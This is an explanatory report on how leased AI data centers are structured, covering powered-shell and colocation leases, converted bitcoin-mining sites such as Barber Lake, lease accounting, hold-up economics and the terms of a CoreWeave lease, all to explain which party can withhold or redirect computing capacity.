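# Who controls leased AI data centers: powered shells, colocation and converted crypto-mining sites

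## The layers of a leased AI data center

A data center is a building that supplies computer hardware with electricity, cooling, network connections and physical security. Training and running large AI models takes thousands of specialized chips, and nearly all of that work happens in data centers. The company whose work runs on the chips often owns neither the chips nor the building. In one common arrangement in 2026, a company known for mining bitcoin owns a site in Texas, a young cloud company rents the building and installs chips in it, and an AI developer pays the cloud company to use them. Whether any of these companies can switch off the machines or reassign them to another user depends on which layer of the site it owns or rents and on the contracts it has signed.

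### From the land to the AI developer

The lowest layer is land. The landlord, the company that leases the site and building to a tenant, may own the land or rent it under a ground lease. AI sites can take a lot of land. Barber Lake, in Colorado City, Texas, has 587 acres around it, according to its owner, Cipher Mining (2025), a bitcoin miner that renamed itself Cipher Digital in May 2026. The landlord recovers the cost of the land through the rent.

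The layer above the land is the grid connection, which consists of power lines, a substation that lowers the voltage, and the utility's agreement to deliver a stated number of megawatts (MW). One megawatt is roughly what 1,000 American households draw. The utility makes its money by selling electricity to either the landlord or the tenant. *Financing the Data Center Boom* (Kohli, Solomakhina and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, calls power the main constraint on new data centers, ahead of capital. Projects that began operating in 2022 had waited five years after requesting a connection, compared with less than three years in 2008.

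The building is usually a large industrial shed of one or two stories, and the landlord collects rent for it. It houses the electrical and cooling equipment. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data center industry, describes how power moves through the facility. Power arrives at high voltage, a converter or substation lowers the voltage, and a central distributor feeds the rest of the building. If the grid fails, batteries called an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) provide power for a few minutes until diesel generators start. Between 70 and 90 percent of the electricity from the distributor goes to the racks, the frames that hold the computers, and 10 to 30 percent powers the cooling, which removes the heat. The facility operator runs the electrical and cooling equipment. It may be the landlord, the tenant or a contractor, and it earns a service fee or, if it is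 the landlord, recovers its costs through the rent.

The next layer is the chips, which cost more than everything beneath them. Kohli and colleagues put construction at $8–14 million per MW before any computers are installed and $21–31 million afterward, so chips and servers account for roughly $13–17 million per MW. The buildings last for decades, but the memorandum estimates that chips last about seven years on average, and perhaps as few as three. A landlord with a 20-year lease will probably house several generations of hardware.

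A cloud operator runs the chips and decides which customer's work they do. Some cloud operators are hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Others are neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave and Fluidstack that specialize in renting out AI chips. Both charge the end customer for using the chips. The end customer is often an AI developer, which sells access to its models and has to use that income to cover its share of the costs of every layer below.

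In 2023, Pilz and Heim divided data centers into four types according to who owns the infrastructure, who owns the hardware and who uses the computing. An enterprise data center houses its owner's hardware for the owner's use. In classic colocation, a specialized company houses hardware that its customers own and use themselves. The other two types are cloud data centers, where a cloud company rents out hardware that it keeps either in its own building or in a colocation company's. A bitcoin miner with a neocloud as its tenant belongs to the last type. This type was less likely to house AI in 2023, when Pilz and Heim estimated that enterprise data centers held 50 to 70 percent of all hardware and their impression was that most large AI clusters were there too. Their scheme also assumes that a building and the power and cooling equipment inside it have the same owner, but many leases signed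 since then treat the two separately.

### Forms of contract

Under a powered-shell lease, the landlord provides the building, and the tenant installs and runs the electrical and cooling equipment. Netzer (2025), in *Understanding Powered Shell Data Centers*, defines a powered shell as a secure building with power brought to the site and fiber close by, but without UPS, generators or cooling. Netzer, who works for the research firm datacenterHawk, puts the cost of building one at $4–8 million per MW, compared with $12–13 million for a turnkey data center, where the landlord also installs the equipment. About 100 of the 130 powered-shell deals that the firm had tracked were in Northern Virginia.

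People use the term "powered shell" loosely, though, so the equipment list in a lease is a better guide to what the landlord provides than the label is. The Canadian law firm Miller Thomson counts backup generators, and occasionally some of the cooling equipment, as part of the shell. It also says tenants pay for committed power, while Netzer says they typically pay by the square foot. If the power doesn't arrive, a tenant that pays per megawatt has an obvious complaint, but one that pays for floor space has to find a promise of power elsewhere in the lease. Kohli and colleagues use the term most broadly, for almost any powered space leased without computers in it, and they include Cipher. Yet Cipher expected to spend $9–11 million per MW of computing load at Barber Lake, which is closer to Netzer's turnkey figure than to his shell figure.

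In turnkey colocation, the landlord provides space with working power distribution and cooling, and the tenant brings only its chips. Retail colocation is the same service for customers who rent some of the racks in a shared room. Pilz and Heim use "wholesale" for deals over whole floors or buildings, and the big AI leases are wholesale deals. In Bitcoin hosting, the site owner also houses and powers customers' mining machines, but the site has much less supporting equipment than a data center.

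Under a triple-net lease, which can cover either a shell or a turnkey building, the tenant pays property taxes, building insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. Hyperscalers often sign on these terms. Cipher instead leased out Barber Lake on a "modified gross" lease, which usually means the landlord pays some of the running costs. Cipher expected to keep 80 to 85 percent of the rent after operating expenses, property taxes and insurance. In chip rental, the customer leases no space but pays to use processors that the cloud operator owns or leases, and need not know where they are.

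| Arrangement | Who owns the building | Who runs power and cooling | Who owns the chips | Who allocates the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered shell | Landlord | Tenant, or an operator it hires | Tenant, or the tenant's own customers | Whoever owns the chips |
| Turnkey colocation | Landlord | Landlord, or an operator it hires | Tenant | Tenant |
| Retail colocation | Colocation company, or its landlord | Colocation company | Each customer, in its own racks | Each customer |
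| Bitcoin hosting | Host, or its landlord | Host | Customer (mining machines) | Customer |
| Triple-net lease | Landlord | Varies; the tenant bears the cost | Tenant | Tenant |
| Chip rental | Cloud operator, or its landlord | Cloud operator, landlord or contractor | Cloud operator, or a company that leases chips to it | Cloud operator assigns chips to customers; each customer chooses its jobs |

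The table gives the usual case, but real sites combine several of its rows. Miller Thomson describes two common ways of filling a powered shell. A hyperscaler may lease it and do all the fit-out, so that the tenant, facility operator and cloud operator are one company. Alternatively, a data center operator may lease the shell, complete most of the fit-out and sublease the capacity to others. A neocloud that subleases this capacity may then rent chips to an AI developer that has no contract with the building's owner.

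### Who maintains the plant

The party that pays for maintenance may not be the one that does it. *Data Center Lease Considerations* (Bishop and Kuschel, 2026), a guide by two Morgan Lewis lawyers, describes three ways to divide the work between landlord and tenant.

The landlord can maintain everything except the tenant's own property. This tends to cost more, but it leaves little doubt about who is responsible for a failure, and it suits a tenant with no experience of running a data center day to day. If the operator performs badly, or a less experienced landlord takes over the building, the tenant will want the right to bring in another operator. A landlord that earns extra money from the service has reason to resist. If the tenant did not secure the right before signing, its remaining remedy may be to terminate the lease, which Bishop and Kuschel warn could be costly.

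In many ordinary single-tenant leases, the landlord looks after the structure, building systems and common areas, and the tenant looks after the premises it rents and its own equipment. A tenant with several sites can hire one operating company for all of them or use its own staff. Some tenants hire an affiliate of the landlord. If the affiliate does a repair badly and the lease makes that repair the tenant's duty, the tenant can be in breach unless the lease is written to prevent this.

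The remaining option makes the tenant responsible for nearly all maintenance and operation and leaves the landlord with limited rights. Experienced tenants often prefer it because they can keep the landlord out once the shell is built. But a tenant with full control also takes on full liability, and if the lease is long, accountants may ask whether the site belongs on the tenant's balance sheet.

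Landlord maintenance suits turnkey colocation and tenant maintenance suits a powered shell, but the pairing is not strict. For example, a tenant can lease a finished building and insist on running it.

### Critical IT load and gross power

A site's size can be given as critical IT load, the electrical power available to the computing equipment, or as gross power, which also includes cooling, conversion losses and the building's other consumption. In September 2025 Cipher agreed to deliver 168 MW of critical IT load at Barber Lake to Fluidstack, supported by at most 244 MW of gross capacity. About 69 percent of the maximum gross power therefore reaches the computers, slightly below the range that Pilz and Heim give. The average overhead is probably smaller than these figures imply, because the 244 MW is a ceiling that presumably has to cover the hottest summer afternoons in West Texas.

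Two months later Cipher Mining (2025) leased the rest of the site to Fluidstack, another 56 MW of gross capacity, of which 39 MW is critical load. The totals are now 300 MW gross and 207 MW of critical load. Both figures are correct and both are in use. The data center directory Baxtel, for example, lists the lease as 300 MW.

The price per megawatt depends on whether it is calculated from critical load or gross capacity. At $9–11 million per MW of critical load, the first 168 MW would cost between $1.5 billion and $1.85 billion. Spread over the 244 MW of gross capacity, the same cost is between $6.2 million and $7.6 million per MW. The original agreement was worth about $3 billion in rent over ten years, which is $1.8 million a year per critical megawatt, or $1.2 million per gross megawatt.

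Critical load is also the better guide to how many chips a site can run. Pilz and Heim considered a server that draws 10.2 kilowatts and holds eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading AI chip of 2023. At that rate, 168 MW would run about 130,000 H100s. It would run fewer chips if each drew more power.

### What a bitcoin mine offers and what has to be rebuilt

Bitcoin miners make money by running specialized machines around the clock, so they spent years acquiring sites with plenty of cheap electricity. They can offer an AI tenant land, a substation and a utility's approval to draw the power. Kohli and colleagues list converting mining sites as one way to avoid the wait for a grid connection.

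Only some conversions begin with a working mine. According to Baxtel's *Cipher Digital*, the company is winding down mining at its Black Pearl site to free the power and land for AI tenants. The directory lists Barber Lake with the AI campuses rather than the operating mines. Cipher supplied a site there that already had power, with little or nothing to convert.

Beyond the substation, a mine has less that an AI data center can use. In *Converting a bitcoin data center into an AI-focused data center*, written for the engineering firm Ramboll, Eisenband (2024) found that a mine typically lacks the building reliability, backup power and cooling that AI needs. Outages matter less in mining because the machines run independently, and the miner loses only the income from those hours. An AI training run ties thousands of chips together, and an interruption also loses whatever they computed since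 the last saved copy.

Crypto mines have little redundancy or backup power. Creative Strategies' *From Bitcoin to AI* describes sites that depend on one or two transmission lines and a few transformers, and that may have no generators. According to the paper, AI data centers often install backup generators with 1.2 to 2.0 times the capacity of the critical IT load, plus uninterruptible power supplies and batteries. At those ratios, a site with 168 MW of critical load would have about 200 to 340 MW of generators.

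Some tenants want much less than that. Analysys Mason (2026), a consultancy, reports that data centers built for neoclouds have moved away from duplicating the whole power system. Several halls share a reserve, and the UPS and generators mainly protect the storage, the network and the software that coordinates the cluster. In countries with reliable grids, there is often not enough diesel generation to keep the AI chips running during an outage. This makes a conversion cheaper, but it also means that anyone who can interrupt the grid supply can shut down the chips.

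Cooling is harder to economize on. A single AI rack often draws 30 to 100 kilowatts or more, and *Integrated Design Principles*, from ASHRAE, the professional society for heating and cooling engineers, discusses densities above 400 kilowatts. Eisenband had a client asking for 200 to 300 kilowatts per rack in 2024 and had heard talk of 800. Fans cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so the operator has to pipe liquid to the equipment, which requires new pumps, pipework and heat exchangers. Loaded racks are also heavy, and Miller Thomson mentions reinforced floor slabs among the features that make a building ready for them. An AI site that serves users or shares a training run with another site also needs fast, high-capacity fiber connections, whereas a mine exchanges very little data with the outside world.

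An AI data center costs far more to build than a mine. A mining site costs $300,000 to $800,000 per MW without the machines, according to cryptonewz (2025). Cipher's budget for Barber Lake is roughly 8 to 25 times as much when both are measured per gross megawatt. Per megawatt of critical load, the budget falls within the $8–14 million that Kohli and colleagues give for AI data centers in general. A miner's site therefore saves its tenant time, but little money on construction.

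How much time this saves is less certain. Miners can convert a facility in under a year, compared with several years for a new data center, according to the same cryptonewz account. Barber Lake has been slower. Cipher signed in September 2025 and promised the first 168 MW by September 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cipher Digital Q3 2026* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the company expected to hand over the data halls from the last quarter of 2026 into the first quarter of 2027. That is 12 to 18 months after signing, still well short of five years.

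### Miners as landlords in 2026

Listed bitcoin miners now earn about a third of their revenue from hosting AI customers, and the share could reach half by the end of 2026. *Bitcoin Miners Now Earn a Third of Their Revenue From AI* (Daodu, 2026) reported this estimate on November 10, from Alexandre Schmidt of CoinShares, an asset manager with a fund that invests in miners. In the spring, CoinShares had forecast a share of up to 70 percent by the end of the year, according to Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Miners Are Under Heavy Profit Pressure, CoinShares Finds*. That figure still appeared in an April Bloomberg headline, *AI Pivot Pushes Bitcoin Miners Toward a 70% Revenue Milestone* (2026). The actual share was roughly 30 percent at the time of the forecast and has barely moved since.

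Listed miners had announced more than $70 billion of AI and similar contracts by the spring, but tenants start paying only when they get their halls, so rent lags far behind. Cipher, for example, recorded its first lease revenue in the third quarter of 2026, from Black Pearl. NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026) notes that several halls there and at Barber Lake had yet to be delivered. Mining brought in $20.8 million of the quarter's $26.7 million in revenue, which leaves at most $6 million for the leases. Meanwhile, the Barber Lake lease has grown from 10 years to 20, and the site's contracted revenue has risen to $9.1 billion. The earlier lease would have come to about $9.0 billion if Fluidstack had used both of its five-year extension options, so the amendment seems to turn those options into a commitment.

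Other miners are well past this stage. Core Scientific billed for 485 MW and took in $215.4 million from colocation in the same quarter, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). CoinShares reports that TeraWulf's income from AI leasing passed its income from mining in the first quarter. By contrast, the head of HIVE Digital Technologies described the company in August as 10 percent AI and 90 percent mining.

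Fourteen companies spent a total of $18.6 billion on capital projects in a single quarter, according to TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026). Six of them already had recurring revenue from AI hosting and similar work, and their capital spending was nearly 15 times that revenue. Outside companies are also investing. In June, Amir (2026) reported in *A top data center provider is spending $500 million* that the data center developer AiOnX had paid $500 million for a major stake in the miner Genesis Digital Assets, whose sites it plans to convert for hyperscalers.

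The tenant at these sites can be a neocloud, a hyperscaler or an AI developer. Fluidstack is a neocloud. Amazon's cloud arm, a hyperscaler, has a 15-year lease with Cipher for 300 MW. Anthropic, an AI developer, leased 191 MW directly from Riot Platforms at its campus in Rockdale, Texas, for 20 years and $9.1 billion, according to Insider Monkey's *Riot Platforms (RIOT) & CleanSpark (CLSK)*.

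## What it means to control computing capacity

A company controls computing capacity to the extent that it can decide who uses it, or whether anyone does. Cipher owns Barber Lake and Fluidstack rents it. Whether either company controls the computing there depends on which of five meanings of "control" is intended.

Legal title is ownership that a court would recognize. Possession means physically holding something, as a tenant does with a data hall it has the keys to. A landlord ordinarily has title without possession. Neither guarantees a legal right to withhold or redirect capacity. That right comes from a contract or the law. A landlord that has leased out a hall for 20 years still owns it, but has normally given up the right to evict the tenant as long as the tenant pays.

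The physical means of control include circuit breakers, cooling valves, doors, network cables and administrator passwords. A technician can have access to these without any right to use them. A landlord might gain that right after a missed payment, for example, but be unable to act because the tenant's own staff run the electrical room. In a dispute, whoever has the means largely decides what happens that day, and legal rights determine who owes damages afterward.

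Finally, a company may have both the right and the means but be unable to afford to use them. For example, a landlord that borrowed heavily to build for a single tenant needs that tenant's rent to pay its lenders.

### Cutting off chips and reassigning them

If a landlord supplies 10 MW of critical load to a hall where a tenant has installed its own chips, the hall holds about 8,000 chips, by Pilz and Heim's figures for H100 servers. If the landlord's staff open the main breaker and keep the backup generators off, the chips will stop when the batteries run out a few minutes later.

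A landlord that cuts the power stops the tenant's computing but gains no computing capacity of its own, because the servers belong to the tenant, run the tenant's software and need the tenant's passwords. If the landlord restores the power, the servers resume the tenant's work.

The landlord has, however, freed 10 MW of electricity. If its agreement with the utility allows, it can quickly send that power to another hall or to its own mining machines. Leasing the hall to another company takes much longer. The landlord cannot redirect the tenant's chips, so it has to remove the tenant and its servers, then find a replacement with chips of its own. At the $13–17 million per MW implied by Kohli and colleagues' estimates, the new chips and servers would cost $130–170 million.

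A cloud operator can redirect chips to another user by changing the settings of the software that assigns machines to customers. If the chips were fully booked, this also withholds them from the previous user. Anyone who can redirect busy chips can therefore withhold them too, but many companies can only withhold them.

Withholding capacity reduces the total amount of computing until the power returns, while redirecting it changes who has it but leaves the total unchanged. Either could satisfy a company that only wants a rival to lose capacity, but a company that wants more for itself needs someone who can redirect it.

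### The accounting test for a lease

Accountants define control over a rented asset in detail because it determines what goes on a company's balance sheet. If a contract contains a lease, the customer generally records the right to use the asset and a debt for the payments it has promised, but it records neither if the contract is only for a service.

The American lease accounting rules, ASC 842, and the international ones, IFRS 16, define a lease in nearly the same way. BDO's accounting guide *Definition of a Lease* reproduces the American version, under which a lease gives the customer the right to control the use of identified property, plant or equipment for a period of time in return for payment. To have control, the customer must have the right to substantially all the economic benefits of using the asset and the right to direct that use. Deloitte's *3.4 Right to Control the Use of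 the Identified Asset* calls these the benefits element and the power element.

Under the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 16 Leases*, the parties can identify an asset by specifying it in the contract, or the asset can become clear when the supplier makes it available. Part of an asset qualifies if it is physically distinct, like one floor of a building. A share of a fiber-optic cable's capacity qualifies only if it amounts to substantially all of that capacity.

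The IFRS Foundation explained in an April 2023 decision that if a supplier has a substantive right to substitute another asset, the supplier controls the use of the asset and there is no lease. The right is substantive only if the supplier can in practice make the swap throughout the period of use and expects to gain more from the swap than it costs. A right to replace the asset for repairs doesn't count.

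A customer with exclusive use of an asset gets its economic benefits. Directing the asset's use means deciding how and for what purpose it operates, including what it produces, when and how much. Operating or maintaining the asset normally doesn't count as directing its use, even if the asset would be useless without that work. The supplier can impose limits to protect its property or staff without taking control away from the customer.

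The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 16 Leases Illustrative Examples* contains two power contracts that show the difference between operating a plant and directing its use. In both, a customer buys all the electricity from a specified plant that the supplier runs. The customer has a lease under the contract that lets it tell the supplier when to generate and how much, but not under the one that fixes the quantity and timing in advance.

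None of the worked examples is about an AI data center, but several are close enough to use.

A leased data hall resembles the accounting example of a shop in a larger retail building. The landlord may move the shopkeeper to a similar unit if it pays for the move, but this would be worthwhile only if an unusually lucrative tenant came along. The shopkeeper therefore has a lease, even though the landlord provides cleaning and security. Moving a hall full of liquid-cooled servers would cost far more, so a tenant with exclusive use of a specified hall almost certainly has a lease too. That tenant controls the hall in the accounting sense, even if the landlord runs the cooling.

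The closest example to a hosted rack is a coffee kiosk in an airport. The coffee company owns the kiosk but doesn't lease the space, because the airport can cheaply move the kiosk to any of several suitable places. Similarly, a bitcoin host that can put a customer's machine in any of a thousand similar slots controls the slot, while the customer controls the machine. If the contract instead reserves a particular cage, and moving the equipment would require new pipework, the customer probably has a lease.

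Rented chip-hours are usually a service. In another of the examples, a freight company promises to carry a quantity of goods and can use any cars from a large pool, so the customer has bought transport rather than leased cars. A cloud operator that can fill an order with any of many similar chips does much the same. Grant Thornton, another accounting firm, explains that the supplier in a service contract controls the assets it uses.

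A cloud contract may contain a lease if an AI developer reserves a specified cluster for several years, has exclusive use of it and chooses what it runs, and the cloud operator has no comparable cluster to offer in its place. The accounting firm Schneider Downs warns that agreements for cloud computing and dedicated servers can contain embedded leases.

The accounting test is a fairly good guide to who may redirect an asset in ordinary times, because deciding what an asset is for comes close to deciding whom it serves, but it is a poor guide to who can withhold the asset. A facility operator has no control in the accounting sense, yet its staff work next to the breaker and could cut the power. A contract can also be a lease even if the supplier may take the asset back when the customer defaults, as with the rail cars in one of the examples.

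Another weakness is that accountants apply the test when the contract begins and repeat it only if the terms change. When they judge a right of substitution, they ignore future events that seemed unlikely at the start. One example from the IFRS Foundation is a future customer agreeing to pay more than the market rate. In a shortage of powered halls, such an offer would tempt a landlord to replace its tenant. The test also covers only the contract between a customer and a supplier, so it leaves out a utility that could cut off power to both.

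### Ownership as residual control

No contract covers everything that might happen to a data center over 20 years. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, built a theory of ownership on these gaps. The parties to a contract can list specific rights over an asset. In this theory, the asset's owner is whoever holds all the rights the contract doesn't list, called residual rights.

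In Grossman and Hart's example, a publisher orders a certain number of copies of a book from a printer. The book sells well and the publisher wants more, but the contract doesn't provide for another print run, so the owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one.

A lease might promise a tenant 168 MW, and the utility might later approve another 50 MW for the site. If the lease had no provision for extra power, the company holding the utility agreement would decide who got it. The cloud operator would have the equivalent right over chips. If a cooling failure forced it to shut down a quarter of a cluster and its contracts set no order of priority, it would choose which customers lost their machines.

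*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines the owner's power more narrowly, as only the right to exclude other people from using an asset. This describes the landlord in the 10 MW example well, since it can shut others out of the building but cannot put their chips to its own use. The paper also distinguishes control from a claim on profits. An investor could receive most of a site's income and have no say in who uses it.

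Under this theory, a landlord has less power than it may seem. An owner keeps only the rights it has not given away. Grossman and Hart note, for example, that an owner may need a lender's permission even to sell a machine. A landlord that has let an entire building has given away most decisions about it until the lease ends. Its residual rights mainly concern what the tenant does not rent, such as a shared substation or spare land. The model also rests on the assumption that the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open, but a court may fill a gap differently.

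Dividing ownership between layers can weaken people's incentive to contribute, which Hart and Moore illustrate with a yacht. A chef, a skipper and a wealthy customer can each make an effort that adds 240 to the value of a cruise. Suppose the chef owns the galley and the skipper owns the hull, and neither part is useful without the other. The customer has to reach a deal with both of them, and if they split the gain equally, he keeps only 80 of the 240 that his effort produces. If one person owned the whole yacht, the customer would need only one deal and would keep 120, so he would be more willing to make the effort.

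An AI developer may depend on a cloud operator that owns the chips and another company that owns the building around them. The building's owner has less control over the computing capacity if other data halls are available, because the cloud operator can move its chips.

### Hold-up

A hold-up occurs when one party has sunk money into a relationship and the other uses this to demand better terms. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) is the standard account and uses a printing press as an example.

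The owner of a printing press charges a publisher $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and the remaining $4,000 just covers what the owner paid for it. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer nearby would pay $3,500 a day. The publisher can then claim hard times and push the price down almost to $3,500, because the owner has no better offer. The $2,000 difference is the "appropriable quasi-rent", the part of the owner's return that the publisher can take. Without the other customer, the publisher could take up to $3,000 a day before the owner would do better by moving the press, which would earn $1,000 a day elsewhere after running costs.

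The press owner can also hold up the publisher. If the publisher produces a newspaper, a threat to remove the press is credible even if doing so would be illegal and a court might forbid it, because even a short interruption is expensive. Klein and colleagues observe that newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers generally don't. Book printing can be delayed or moved to a press in another city. By this reasoning, an AI service that answers users all day is more exposed to such a threat than a training run that can resume from a saved copy, although idle chips are costly in both cases.

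In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) sets out the more general premises. People cannot foresee everything, so complex contracts are incomplete. Some people will exploit the gaps when the stakes are high enough. Some investments are also specific, meaning they lose value if their owner has to put them to another use or sell to another user. A buyer may have many bidders to choose from before it signs, but after both sides have made specific investments, each depends on the other.

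A neocloud and its landlord fit this pattern, but not perfectly. The tenant can move its chips, but they are only useful in a hall with enough power and cooling, and a new grid connection can take five years. Much of the tenant's dependence therefore comes from the shortage of halls. While halls are scarce, a tenant that leaves has nowhere to put its chips, and the landlord can lease the hall to someone else. In a glut, the tenant can threaten to leave, and the landlord would be left with an expensive building it cannot move.

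One remedy is to buy the other party's asset. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), a Nobel lecture, describes a power plant built beside a coal mine. Their contract doesn't specify how much ash the coal may contain, so the mine's owner can deliver ashy coal and demand a high price for anything cleaner. If the plant's owner buys the mine, it can order cleaner coal. But the mine's manager then needs the new owner's permission to try out ideas, and expects the owner to take some of the gain, so she has less reason to develop them. If an AI developer bought out a bitcoin miner, the miner's employees might likewise become less eager to look for cheap power.

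Economists disagree about what hold-up does. In Grossman and Hart's model, the parties have the same information and can renegotiate at no cost, so they always reach a deal and nobody turns off the machines. The damage occurs earlier, because a company that expects to lose part of its return invests less. Hart adds that an upfront payment can fix this if the parties can write the investment into the contract. Williamson is more concerned with the parties' later failure to adapt to change. If a landlord does cut off a tenant, at least one assumption of Grossman and Hart's model does not hold, perhaps because one side is out of money or the two disagree about the facts.

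### Contracts, courts and reputation

There is a good case that hold-up theory exaggerates a landlord's leverage. The parties can sign a long-term contract that fixes the rent and the remedies for breach, and the tenant can sue if the landlord breaks it. Williamson, drawing on the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, notes that the possibility of a lawsuit limits what either side can credibly threaten, even if neither sues.

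Reputation also discourages landlords from exploiting their tenants. Klein and colleagues argue that a company will keep its word if the future business it would lose is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Few companies can rent 100 MW or more, and they would hear about a landlord that had shut down a tenant to get a higher rent. A miner that did this would risk losing tenants for the other sites it hopes to lease out.

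Courts can be slow to resolve contract disputes. Klein and colleagues cite Westinghouse, which canceled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later, the lawsuits were still undecided, and the customers that had settled had accepted substantially less than their contracts promised. Three years is a large part of an AI chip's life. A tenant may get an emergency order much sooner, but even a few days without power could be expensive.

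Reputation does little to restrain a company that has no future business to protect. If a relationship has a known last period, each side can gain by cheating at the end, and if both foresee this, trust can fail from the start. Klein and colleagues think a brand that the owner can sell reduces the problem, because cheating lowers the brand's price. This gives little protection to a tenant whose landlord is a nearly bankrupt crypto miner with one site.

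Klein (1996) argues in *Why Hold-Ups Occur* that courts and reputation together create a range of market conditions in which both parties do better by keeping their agreement. A hold-up occurs when conditions move outside that range.

Klein's main example is Fisher Body, which in 1919 signed a ten-year contract to make car bodies for General Motors. General Motors agreed to buy almost all its closed bodies from Fisher at cost plus 17.6 percent. According to Klein's *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, the contract worked well for more than five years, until demand for the bodies jumped. Fisher then profited from the cost-plus price and refused to invest in a plant near General Motors' factories in Flint, Michigan. General Motors bought the rest of the company in 1926. Ronald Coase, the economist whose 1937 article began this line of research, later denied that Fisher had taken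 advantage of General Motors, so the case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It still illustrates how a long contract can give one side leverage, because General Motors' promise to buy from Fisher kept it from switching to another supplier.

Long contracts also allow more time for something to go wrong, as Williamson points out. A 20-year AI lease will probably outlast more than one swing in the price of computing. The objection holds for most of those years, but the leverage returns if rents move far from the contract price or one of the parties is close to failing.

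### Four questions for each layer

The same four questions apply to a landlord, a facility operator, a cloud operator or anyone else involved in a site. Each question needs separate answers for withholding computing capacity and for redirecting it.

A landlord's right to interrupt a tenant's service depends on the contract and the law, and is often conditional. The landlord may have no such right while the tenant pays, but gain one after a default or in an emergency.

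A party's practical ability to control computing capacity depends on whether it can reach the breaker, the valves, the doors and the passwords, and whether the user has a way around them. A landlord that controls the grid supply has much less leverage over a tenant with its own generators and fuel.

Ways of cutting off a user's computing capacity differ in speed. Opening a breaker takes seconds, an eviction may take months, and waiting for a lease to expire takes years. How much the speed matters depends on how long the user needs to get a court order or move its work elsewhere, since a slow threat gives the user a chance to do either.

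A landlord that shut down a tenant's 10 MW hall would lose about $49,000 a day in rent if the tenant stopped paying, based on the original Barber Lake rent of $1.8 million a year per critical megawatt. It might also owe damages, default on its loans and deter future tenants. The cost would be lower if another company were waiting to take the hall at a higher rent.

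## What a landlord may do under an AI data center lease

Applied Digital, a data center developer, had to file one of its AI leases with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and much of the lease is public in the company's *Form 8-K/A* (2025). On August 28, 2025, an Applied Digital subsidiary leased Building 4 on the company's campus in Ellendale, North Dakota, to CoreWeave. The building has six data halls, each with 25 MW of critical IT load, or 150 MW in total.

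The public copy omits the rent, the length of the lease, many time limits and all of the schedules (attachments with the technical details). Two earlier leases on the campus give a rough idea of the rent. According to Applied Digital's *Form 8-K* (2025), Building 3, which also has 150 MW, should bring in about $4 billion over roughly 15 years. That is about $22 million a month, or $1.8 million a year per megawatt, the same as at Barber Lake. The examples below assume that Building 4 earns a similar rent.

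### Possession and the landlord's physical access

In clause 1.4, the landlord promises CoreWeave "quiet enjoyment", a standard lease term that means use of the premises without interference from the landlord. Lenders that foreclose on the landlord also have to leave CoreWeave in place, unless CoreWeave is in default. The landlord has no general right to keep CoreWeave out. CoreWeave's staff may enter at any hour of any day, but they have to pass through a security system of guards, keycards and cameras that the landlord controls.

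The landlord also operates the facility, as is usual for turnkey space. Under clause 8.1, it maintains the power distribution, liquid cooling, batteries, backup power and fire suppression, while CoreWeave maintains the inside of the halls and its own equipment. CoreWeave must order its connections to outside network carriers through the landlord, which houses them in two rooms in the building. The landlord's staff could therefore stop the computing by cutting off the electricity, the cooling or the network.

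Clause 1.2.1.2.2 is the closest thing in the public text to a ban on power cuts. The landlord promises not to take any action that reduces the electricity, water or other utilities it has to provide, unless CoreWeave consents. The promise has no exception for a tenant that is behind on its rent. A landlord could argue that the clause protects only the site's utility capacity and doesn't cover switching off a breaker inside the building, because the promise sits next to one about zoning and similar laws and mentions utility connection fees. But the words "any action" make that argument hard to win.

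The landlord may lawfully take equipment out of service for maintenance, and it sets the schedule. CoreWeave can ask for a change 30 days ahead, but it has to pay the extra cost, and the landlord has to agree only if it reasonably can.

### Rent and the ways out of the lease

CoreWeave pays rent on the power capacity it has contracted for. Under item 8, the monthly rent for each hall is a fixed rate multiplied by 25,000 kilowatts. The landlord bills separately for the electricity the building consumes, so if CoreWeave ran a hall at half load, it would save on electricity but still owe the full rent.

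Colocation companies may bill for either reserved or used power, according to *Activating the Colo Model*, a guide to colocation agreements by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Billing for reserved power protects the landlord's income, but it also lets CoreWeave leave all 150 MW idle for as long as it pays. Nothing in the public text allows the landlord to take back unused power and give it to another company.

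Even if CoreWeave is unhappy with the service, clause 3.2 requires it to pay the full rent, with no deductions except those the lease expressly allows.

Under clause 2.4, CoreWeave may end the lease early for any reason, but only if it pays all of the base rent for the remaining term. At Building 3's average rent, leaving with ten years to go would cost about $2.7 billion. CoreWeave would save little beyond its electricity bill, so threatening to leave this way would give it little leverage over the landlord. Defaulting might cost less, because the damages would depend partly on how quickly the landlord found another tenant, and the lease caps CoreWeave's liability. The public copy omits the amount of the cap.

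Clause 2.4 and the recent market trend both favor the landlord. In October 2025, DLA Piper's *Navigating hyperscale lease terms and termination rights* (2025) described growing demand from tenants for termination rights. Several tenants had left major leases that year, and some developers were left with empty buildings. By August 2026, lenders had become less willing to accept the risk of tenants leaving. Peter Bergan, a partner at Vinson & Elkins, told Facilities Dive (2026) that hyperscalers used to be able to end a lease by paying part of the remaining rent, but that such rights were starting to disappear.

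CoreWeave can leave the lease more cheaply if the landlord delivers the building late enough. The landlord first owes it credits against future rent, which change in stages as the delay grows. If the delay passes a final deadline, CoreWeave may terminate the lease. These are its only remedies, so it cannot claim damages for the months when it had nowhere to install its chips. According to Bergan, landlords now resist even termination rights for missed construction deadlines, so CoreWeave did fairly well to get one.

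The landlord may not regain the building when the first term ends, because CoreWeave has three options to extend the lease, each for five years. If the first term is about 15 years, as in the earlier leases, CoreWeave could stay for about 30 years. It must extend for all its halls at once and give notice within a set period. If it misses that period or is in default, the landlord can treat the option as lost.

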